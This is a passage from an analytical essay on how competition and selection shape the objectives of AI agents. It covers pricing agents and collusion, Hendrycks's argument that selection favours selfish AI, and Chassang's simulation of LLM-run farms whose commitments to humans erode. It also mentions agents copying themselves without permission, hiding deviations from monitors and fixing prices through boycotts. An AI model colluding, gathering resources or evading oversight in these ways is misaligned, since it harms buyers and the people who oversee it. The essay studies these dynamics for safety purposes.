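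| Who chooses the weight | α | Price | Combined profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, openly | −1/3 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| Each firm, in secret | 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| One developer paid a share of both firms' profits | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The last row is the worst for buyers. A developer that supplies both sellers and takes a cut from each wants the monopoly price, and it can get that price without any contact between the sellers. Either firm could gain by secretly switching to a selfish agent, so the developer would have to prevent this, perhaps by keeping control of the agents' settings. A developer that charges a flat fee does not have this incentive, though it may still want to keep both customers happy.

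An animal that helps others reduces its own chances of having offspring. When an AI agent spares a rival, however, its owner loses money, and the agent loses nothing unless the owner replaces it. Replacement can take a long time if the owner cannot tell what a selfish agent would have earned. In the market with similar goods, the owner may never want to replace a moderately generous agent.

A developer can also consider people whose interests do not affect selection. In the models above, buyers' losses have no effect on which sellers prosper. But buyers can complain to a regulator or a newspaper, and a developer may care about them anyway. In Vending-Bench Arena, only money counted towards an operator's score, and Claude Opus 5.5 still refused to collude. If Andon Labs had kept copying whichever operator earned most, it might have ended up with a different kind of agent.

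Developers can change an agent's objective much faster than evolution changes preferences. An operator can change a prompt in seconds, and a developer can retrain a model in far less time than a human generation. As Alger and Weibull explain, evolutionary models are usually interpreted as assuming that behaviour settles quickly and preferences change slowly, so we can work out the equilibrium first and then see who earned more. A firm that adjusts its agent's objective every week may be comparing profits from a market that has not reached equilibrium, especially if the agents learn as slowly as the Q-learning programs did.

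An agent's objective is also a weaker commitment than a human temperament because developers can change it quickly. Others take a person's well-known temper seriously because the person cannot easily give it up for an afternoon. But an agent's objective may be easier to prove, because a firm could let an auditor inspect the reward function and confirm that the same version is running. Without such proof, rivals can sometimes infer the objective from how the agent responds to price changes. However, they see only its conduct, and a strong weight on their profit can look much like a plan to collude.

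### Market share and meetings between copies

Unlike most animals, a successful software agent can have thousands of exact copies. These copies may meet often because the model has a large market share, but that alone does not give it a high σ, which measures assortment. If a model runs 60% of all agents and pairs form at random, its copies meet one another 60% of the time, but every other agent also meets them 60% of the time. σ is the difference between these two chances, so it is 0.

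The donation game shows what follows. Suppose that all copies of one model give and all other agents do not:

| Share of agents that give | Assortment σ | Average payoff of a giver | Average payoff of a non-giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

A larger share raises everyone's payoff by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. Only σ decides who is ahead.

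Market share does matter to a developer that chooses for all its copies at once. With a share s, a rule x and other agents that do y, its copies earn on average

(1 − s) · π(x, y) + s · π(x, x)

The developer's objective again matches the preferences of homo moralis, with κ equal to the developer's market share. At a 60% share, making every copy give raises its users' average payoff from 0 to 0.80, so a developer that wants its users to do well should do it. In this game, giving raises their average payoff at any share above 1/3.

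But the rival models' users now get 1.80 without giving anything. If customers choose the model that earns most, they will switch to a rival, and once the developer's share drops below 1/3, its remaining users would be better off if nobody gave. A dominant developer therefore has a reason to build agents that are generous to everyone, but doing so could lose it customers. It can avoid this if its agents recognise one another and give only to copies of themselves. That protects its users from free riders and has the same effect as assortment, since only givers benefit from giving. But like the parochial types, these agents give nothing to anyone else.

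Real assortment among AI agents could arise if a company's purchasing and planning agents dealt mostly with one another and ran on the same model, if a marketplace matched agents from the same provider, or if agents chose partners by their labels. In a market, such assortment would be bad for buyers, because moralist sellers in the Cournot duopoly charge more than selfish ones.

### Does competition select selfish AI?

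Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet all the conditions evolution needs: variation, some way for traits to carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. He expects companies and armed forces under competitive pressure to adopt the systems that perform best, even if those systems deceive people or gather power, and the next generation to resemble the ones that spread. He also doubts that the mechanisms that made humans altruistic would protect us. Kinship, for example, would lead AIs to favour other AIs over people, and reciprocity gives an AI little reason to cooperate with humans who have nothing to offer it.

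The results on hidden preferences support part of this. If firms cannot see each other's objectives, and similar firms are no more likely to meet than dissimilar ones, an agent that sacrifices profit for its rivals will lose ground to one that does not. Hendrycks's remark about kinship is also consistent with the calculation for copies. Assortment among AI agents can sustain their regard for one another, but it does not create regard for the people they deal with.

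However, he uses "selfish" as biologists do when they speak of selfish genes, for traits that help an AI system to spread at others' expense. A pricing agent with α = 0 maximises its owner's profit, but it may have no tendency to preserve or copy itself. The two kinds of selfishness can be entirely unrelated. A firm may choose an agent with α = −1/3 because spite towards the rival earns the firm money, but it would have no use for an agent that protected itself from replacement.

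Competition can push α away from 0. When weights are visible, it pushes them below 0 in the quantity market and above 0 among sellers of similar goods. In the evolutionary results, whether selection favors regard for others depends on what rivals can see, how they react and whom the agents meet.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The selfish machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they compare it to domestication. Breeders look ahead and select the traits they want, and AI developers can likewise select for obedience and a lack of aggression. They argue that even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish machines if buyers choose docile ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

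The comparison with domestication is a good answer to the claim that selfishness is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about outsiders. Breeders select for what suits the owner, and a good guard dog is not kind to strangers. Firms that buy pricing agents want profit, so domestication by them would produce agents loyal to sellers and indifferent to buyers. Breeders can also select only for traits they notice, so an agent that behaves well in tests and collects more money elsewhere would appeal to these firms.

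The behaviour of current models does not fully fit either account. Language models have shown regard for other models without being given that objective. The models in the Arena also differed widely in their willingness to collude, so competition has not yet made them all behave alike. This is weak evidence against Hendrycks's prediction, which concerns a longer period and much stronger competition, but it does suggest that developers still have room to choose.

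Developers would have much less room to choose agents' objectives if agents could acquire computers and copy themselves without permission. The number of copies would then depend on the resources each agent could gather, as in the evolutionary models, rather than on an owner's profit or preferences. An agent's copies might also start out on the same machines and deal mainly with one another. σ could then be high, and selection could favour agents that treat their own copies very well.

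## A simulated farm economy in which agents' principles evolve

If AI agents could gather resources and copy themselves, developers would still write the first agents' principles, but selection would determine which principles lasted. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies this in a simulated economy of farms run by language models without human control. Each farm can send some of its beer to humans, but only the beer it keeps helps it grow. Chassang asks whether the farms can keep one another generous by choosing whom to trade with.

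### One round on the farms

Each simulation starts with 50 barley farms and 50 hops farms. They all have the same constitution, which the language model reads before every decision. At the start of each round, every farm chooses between two seeds of different colours to plant, and has to learn from experience which colours grow well. Each barley farm then meets a random hops farm, and each sees the main points of the other's constitution. They turn their crops into beer only if both approve the trade.

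Each farm next decides what share of its beer to send to humans, in steps of 10%, and invests the rest in expansion. Every round, 40 of the 100 farms close and new ones replace them. A farm's chance of winning each new farm is proportional to what it invested, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

The model also revises every constitution each round, mainly to record what the farm has learned about seeds. For each farm, there is a 25% chance that the model also picks one of the ten slots for principles and fills it from scratch, using only information from the latest round. These revisions can weaken or remove a commitment to humans without anyone intending it.

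### Why plain altruism disappears

In the mathematical version of the model, each farm puts a weight a on humans. This is separate from α, since it concerns people outside the group of traders. A farm with one unit of beer chooses the share s that maximises

log(1 − s) + a · log s

The logarithms make each extra sip count for less, so a farm with any positive weight divides its beer. (With a plain weighted sum, it would keep everything below a = 1 and give everything away above it.) The best share is

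s = a / (1 + a)

A farm with a = 1 sends half of its beer to humans, one with a = 0.25 sends a fifth, and a selfish farm sends nothing.

Only the remaining 1 − s makes a farm grow. Suppose that every farm makes one unit of beer, 99 farms send half of it to humans, and one farm keeps it all. The altruists invest 0.5 each and the selfish farm invests 1. If selfish farms make up a share u of the population, they win

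u / [u + 0.5 · (1 − u)]

of the new farms. That is 2% when they are 1% of the population. With 40% of farms changing hands each round, their share rises to 1.4% after one round. Leaving luck aside, they are the majority after 15 rounds and more than 90% after 24, by which time humans receive less than 5% of the beer instead of almost half.

Evolutionary theorists call this process replicator dynamics. A type becomes more common when it invests more than the average farm and rarer when it invests less. The calculation does not include humans' gains.

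### Refusing to trade with selfish farms

No farm can make beer alone, so the others can hurt a selfish farm by refusing its crop. Chassang tested a constitution with an extra principle, under which a farm rejects any partner that does not commit to sending humans at least 40% of its beer. If all the other farms enforce this principle, a lone selfish farm makes no beer and cannot grow.

But enforcers still accept altruists who trade with anybody. Such altruists never turn down a partner, so they do slightly better than enforcers whenever there are selfish farms around. They also give the selfish farms someone to trade with. The table shows how much beer each type of farm invests on average if all sharers send half to humans:

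| Enforcers, altruists, selfish farms | Enforcer | Altruist | Selfish farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 38%, 2% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 40%, 58%, 2% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Selfish farms do worst when enforcers are the majority and best otherwise. Without selfish farms, enforcers and altruists grow equally fast, so random revisions can reduce the number of enforcers before they are needed.

The enforcers could also refuse to trade with altruists who deal with selfish farms. But the same problem recurs, because a farm can then drop this second rule without being punished and gain some extra trades. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable.

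### A rule that protects itself

A rule that refers to itself solves this problem. A farm with such a rule, called a recursive enforcer, sends beer to humans and rejects partners that do not. It also rejects partners whose own rules lack any of these requirements, including this one. A farm that weakens any part of the rule loses its trade with every farm that still follows all of it.

Rare newcomers can then trade only with one another. If they make up a share u of the population and keep all their beer, each invests u on average, while each enforcer invests 0.5 · (1 − u). At u = 5%, each newcomer invests 0.05 and each enforcer 0.475, so the newcomers die out. Recursive enforcement is therefore evolutionarily stable.

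An all-selfish population is also stable, and is harder to displace than a population of enforcers. Selfish farms start to outgrow enforcers once they exceed a third of the population, while enforcers must exceed two thirds to outgrow selfish farms.

Evolutionary stability concerns a single small invasion of a very large population. In a small population where mutations never stop, luck will sooner or later carry one type past its threshold. Chassang works out the chance that a single newcomer's type takes over all N farms. For a selfish newcomer among enforcers it is

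1 / (2 − s)^(N − 1)

and for an enforcer among selfish farms it is

[(1 − s) / (2 − s)]^(N − 1)

With ten farms and s = 0.5, these chances are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 19,683. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population is made up entirely of enforcers just 0.2% of the time.

This describes a very long run, because with 100 farms a lone selfish newcomer would succeed about four times in a billion billion attempts. This kind of bad luck can't explain a collapse within 100 rounds, but a steady loss of enforcers can. If 40% of farms change hands each round, and enforcers who turn selfish never turn back, the boycott keeps selfish farms below the one-third mark only if fewer than about 4% of enforcers turn selfish per round. At higher rates, new selfish farms appear faster than the boycott can remove them, and they pass that mark.

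The simulations were probably near this limit. Each round, a farm's sharing principle had a 2.5% chance of being randomly rewritten, and ordinary revisions could also weaken it. Chassang also points out that there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it.

### Sharing only from a position of strength

Recursive enforcers' share of the population falls quickly once they are in the minority, because they keep giving away beer and refusing to trade with most partners. Pragmatic enforcers stop doing both when they are too few. In one of Chassang's calculations, they trade with everyone while they make up less than 50% of the population, and only with one another above that. They send no beer to humans until they reach 85%, then gradually increase the amount to half of their beer at 95%.

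The next table shows average investment when each kind of enforcer faces selfish farms:

| Enforcers' share of farms | Recursive enforcer | Its selfish rival | Pragmatic enforcer | Its selfish rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

A pragmatic enforcer never invests less than a selfish farm. When pragmatic farms make up less than 50% of the population, the two types grow equally fast, so their numbers drift by chance. If the pragmatic farms pass 50%, they grow faster than the selfish ones. Chassang proves that, as mutations become very rare, a population of these two types spends at least half the time with every farm pragmatic. With ten farms and the thresholds above, that share is about 99%, compared with 0.2% for recursive enforcers.

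The drawback of this resilience is that humans receive nothing while pragmatic enforcers are below 85%. During that time, an observer would also find it hard to tell a pragmatic enforcer that is waiting for better conditions from a selfish farm. The two have different constitutions, but the difference only matters if the pragmatic enforcer still follows its constitution when conditions improve.

### What happened when language models ran the farms

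Chassang ran ten simulations of 100 rounds for each starting constitution, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each constitution told the farms to send at least half of their beer to humans, except that the pragmatic one lowered this to 30% when the trading partner had no commitment to share. The averages over the ten runs were:

| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of beer sent | Beer produced | Successful trades |
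|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2,371 | 14% | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 3,412 | 22% | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 3,472 | 27% | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 4,334 | 33% | 13,162 | 77% |

Humans would have received about 8,500 units if the altruists had kept sending half. They received little more than a quarter of that, and even the pragmatic farms delivered only about half.

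Recursive enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer than ordinary enforcers did, but they turned down so many trades that the total was smaller. Humans therefore received practically the same amount from both. Pragmatic farms delivered about a quarter more than either, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

None of the constitutions lasted. In the final 20 rounds, farms that had started with one of the first three sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic farms sent a larger share than the enforcers throughout, but their share also fell. The commitments usually faded gradually, becoming weaker or conditional or giving way to notes on growth and seeds, and many constitutions still mentioned humans at the end.

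The pragmatic farms also ranked first when Chassang repeated the simulations with the small open model Qwen3-8B, and in two single-run comparisons with GPT-5-mini. The ranking of ordinary and recursive enforcers was less stable, and in one of the GPT-5-mini comparisons the ordinary enforcers delivered more than the recursive ones.

It is less certain that the pragmatic farms did better for the reason the theory gives. In the theory they send nothing when they are few, but in the simulation their constitution never prescribed sending less than 30%. Unlike the other farms, they also saw the average share that all farms had sent in the previous round. Their constitution mentioned returning beer to humans in three principles, whereas the altruists' mentioned it in one, so a pragmatic farm that lost its sharing principle to a random rewrite could still find hints of it elsewhere in the list. Testing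 a constitution that merely repeated the sharing principle several times would show how much of the improvement came from repetition.

### A boycott with humans as its beneficiaries

The enforcers refuse to deal with anyone who breaks the rule, as a cartel would to punish a member that undercuts it. The recursive version extends the refusal to anyone who still deals with the rule-breaker. Claude Opus 5's conditional wholesale discounts in the vending machine simulation were a milder form of the same method. On the farms, the rule burdens the members and benefits people outside the group.

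That makes the boycott harder to sustain than a price cartel's. Cartel members earn more if everybody obeys, while a population of farms that all share with humans grows no faster than before and has less to invest. If followers of the rule gave up nothing (s = 0), rule-breakers would need to exceed half of the population to win, instead of a third. Chassang draws a similar contrast with human societies, where punishing cheats can help the whole group prosper.

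The proof that recursive enforcement resists rare newcomers doesn't depend on where the beer goes. A rule to reject any partner that charges less than a certain price, or that trades with someone who does, would resist them in the same way. Developers who teach agents to run boycotts on behalf of humans are therefore also teaching them a technique for fixing prices. Even in Chassang's simulations, farms were still rejecting a significant share of partners at the end, when doing so no longer got much beer to humans.

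The boycott works by keeping selfish farms from multiplying. It also differs from the threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games, because farms follow the principles they inherited and do not plan ahead to avoid punishment. Patience therefore has no effect here, although it determined whether sellers could collude.

But the boycott works only if the farms depend on one another. If one owner grew both barley and hops, it could make beer without a partner and ignore the boycott. Chassang accepts that this kind of enforcement cannot work if production becomes concentrated and integrated. It could still work if a few companies supplied most of the underlying language models, as long as many separate agents used them.

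### How well partners can read one another

In the simulations, a partner saw whether a farm was committed to sharing, what percentage it had promised, and whether it restricted its own trades. A farm could not lie about any of these. If lying were possible and partners never noticed, a farm that promised half of its beer and secretly kept everything would spread as fast as a selfish farm among plain altruists. If partners sometimes noticed and refused it, the lying farm would still outgrow honest farms unless they caught it in more than half of its meetings.

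Small departures are harder to stop. The enforcers' constitution required farms to send 50% but required their partners to promise only 40%. A farm that lowered its share to 40% could therefore invest 20% more without losing any partners.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how far such small departures can lead, even with humans in charge. In their model, firms own machines, and the software inside each machine decides how much of its output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people. The new machines run the same software. For example, suppose that machines wear out after one round and that H machines, sharing a fixed supply of electricity, produce 4H/(H + 1) units:

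| Machines | Output | Used to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |

People are best off with one machine. But software that builds slightly more than one replacement spreads faster, and the number of machines rises until all their output goes into replacing them.

Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly which software each machine runs. Machines that build too many copies of themselves then sell for less, firms use fewer of them, and their software dies out. But if buyers have only a noisy signal of what a machine does, no matter how accurate, Ely and Szentes find that the only stable outcome is the last row, with nothing left for people.

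The reason is that small deviations are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose software that deviates by x spreads faster by x, but the market's reaction slows it by 10x². A deviation of 0.2 gains 0.2 and loses 0.4, so it fails. A deviation of 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.001, so it spreads, and the next small deviation starts from the new level.

The result concerns where such an economy ends up, not how soon it gets there. Software with an advantage of 1% per round needs about 70 rounds to double its numbers relative to the rest. The people in the model also only buy, sell and own firms, whereas a real government could inspect machines or ban some of them. Still, the result is a serious problem for Chassang's enforcers, whose boycott depends on reading constitutions correctly.

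Chassang recognises that a constitution may be hard to verify. Anthropic publishes a good deal about the one it gives Claude, but an outsider cannot easily check that the model applies it to every important decision, and checking might expose a company's trade secrets. Agents could instead judge their partners by their past conduct. That would catch a farm that promised half and kept everything, but a noisy record would still allow the small deviations that Ely and Szentes describe.

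### Selection without copying

Chassang also assumes that a farm with more resources makes more copies of itself. A system described in *Economy of Minds* (2026) already works somewhat like this. Its agents earn wealth by contributing to solved tasks, and the wealthier ones survive longer and are more likely to produce the next variants. For most agents, though, the owner decides how many copies to run. Chassang notes that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents apparently used a message board to spread ideas rather than full copies of themselves.

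Selection can also work through users who imitate one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three language models and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models had written their strategies in advance as short computer programs. After each set of games, every user compared results with another user picked at random and could copy that user's choice. They copied half the time if both had earned the same, and up to 73% of the time if the other had earned more.

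Three games tested different kinds of shared problem. One was a public-goods game, one required enough contributors to prevent a disaster, and one involved a shared resource that overuse could destroy. After 2,000 generations the results were as follows, with welfare measured from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
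|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public-goods game, the group's contributions were doubled and then shared equally among its members. A contributor got back half of each point in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to luck in how groups form. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and others can imitate their success, but a group of 64 is almost never made up entirely of collective users.

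The agents in these games were anonymous and had to play with whoever was in their group, so they could not boycott anyone. The outcome in large groups is roughly what Chassang's model predicts for altruists who accept every partner. But here no agent copied itself, and people made every choice about which agents to use. Human control did not protect the group, because each user looked only at their own results.

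Welfare also depended on the model. In the public-goods game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies cooperated often enough to keep welfare high even when everyone used them, while GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies brought welfare close to the minimum. Yet in groups of 64 playing that game, GPT-5.4 Mini with the selfish instruction became the most popular choice, with 65% of users choosing it.

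### When people reward more than growth

Chassang assumes that humans have no control at all, which describes a speculative future. Brennan and colleagues model the opposite case. Copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. People reward one of these choices, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

Suppose that people reward the task 80% of the time and good conduct 20% of the time, and that the rewarded choice is the same for all copies in a generation. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, but if all copies do so, they all die out the first time people reward good conduct, which happens after five generations on average. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct. But on the farms, only expansion earns new farms, so the same reasoning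 favours sending nothing to humans.

An agent with fixed weights on the two goals cannot match these frequencies everywhere. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. Brennan and colleagues therefore prefer an agent that learns from experience how often people reward each choice in each kind of situation. They call this socialization. In their simplest version, after n encounters with a situation, k of which rewarded the task, the agent chooses the task with probability

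(1 + k) / (2 + n)

After 100 encounters in which people never rewarded breaking a rule, the agent breaks it about 1% of the time. If a developer then trains the agent in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, it breaks the rule about 10% of the time after ten encounters there and half the time after 100. Longer socialization takes longer to undo, but violations become more common well before it is undone.

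An agent that forgets old experience is easier to corrupt. Chassang's simulated farms had this weakness because their constitutions were their only memory, and each revision was based only on the latest round. A fixed prohibition does not weaken in this way, but it also stays in place even if it is mistaken. Brennan and colleagues see a stronger case for prohibitions when a single violation could end the agent's deployment.

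Chassang, too, sees a role for people in practice. One proposal is to train agents to recognise misconduct in others, preserve the evidence and report it. Another is to reserve a more capable model for monitoring, as doctors reserve certain antibiotics, so that other agents cannot adapt to it before people need it. Both would make it harder for agents to hide what they do, and the boycott is weakest when they can hide it.

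Socialization can teach an agent only the judgments of the people who reward it. Like domestication, it would therefore tend to make a pricing agent loyal to its owner rather than to buyers.
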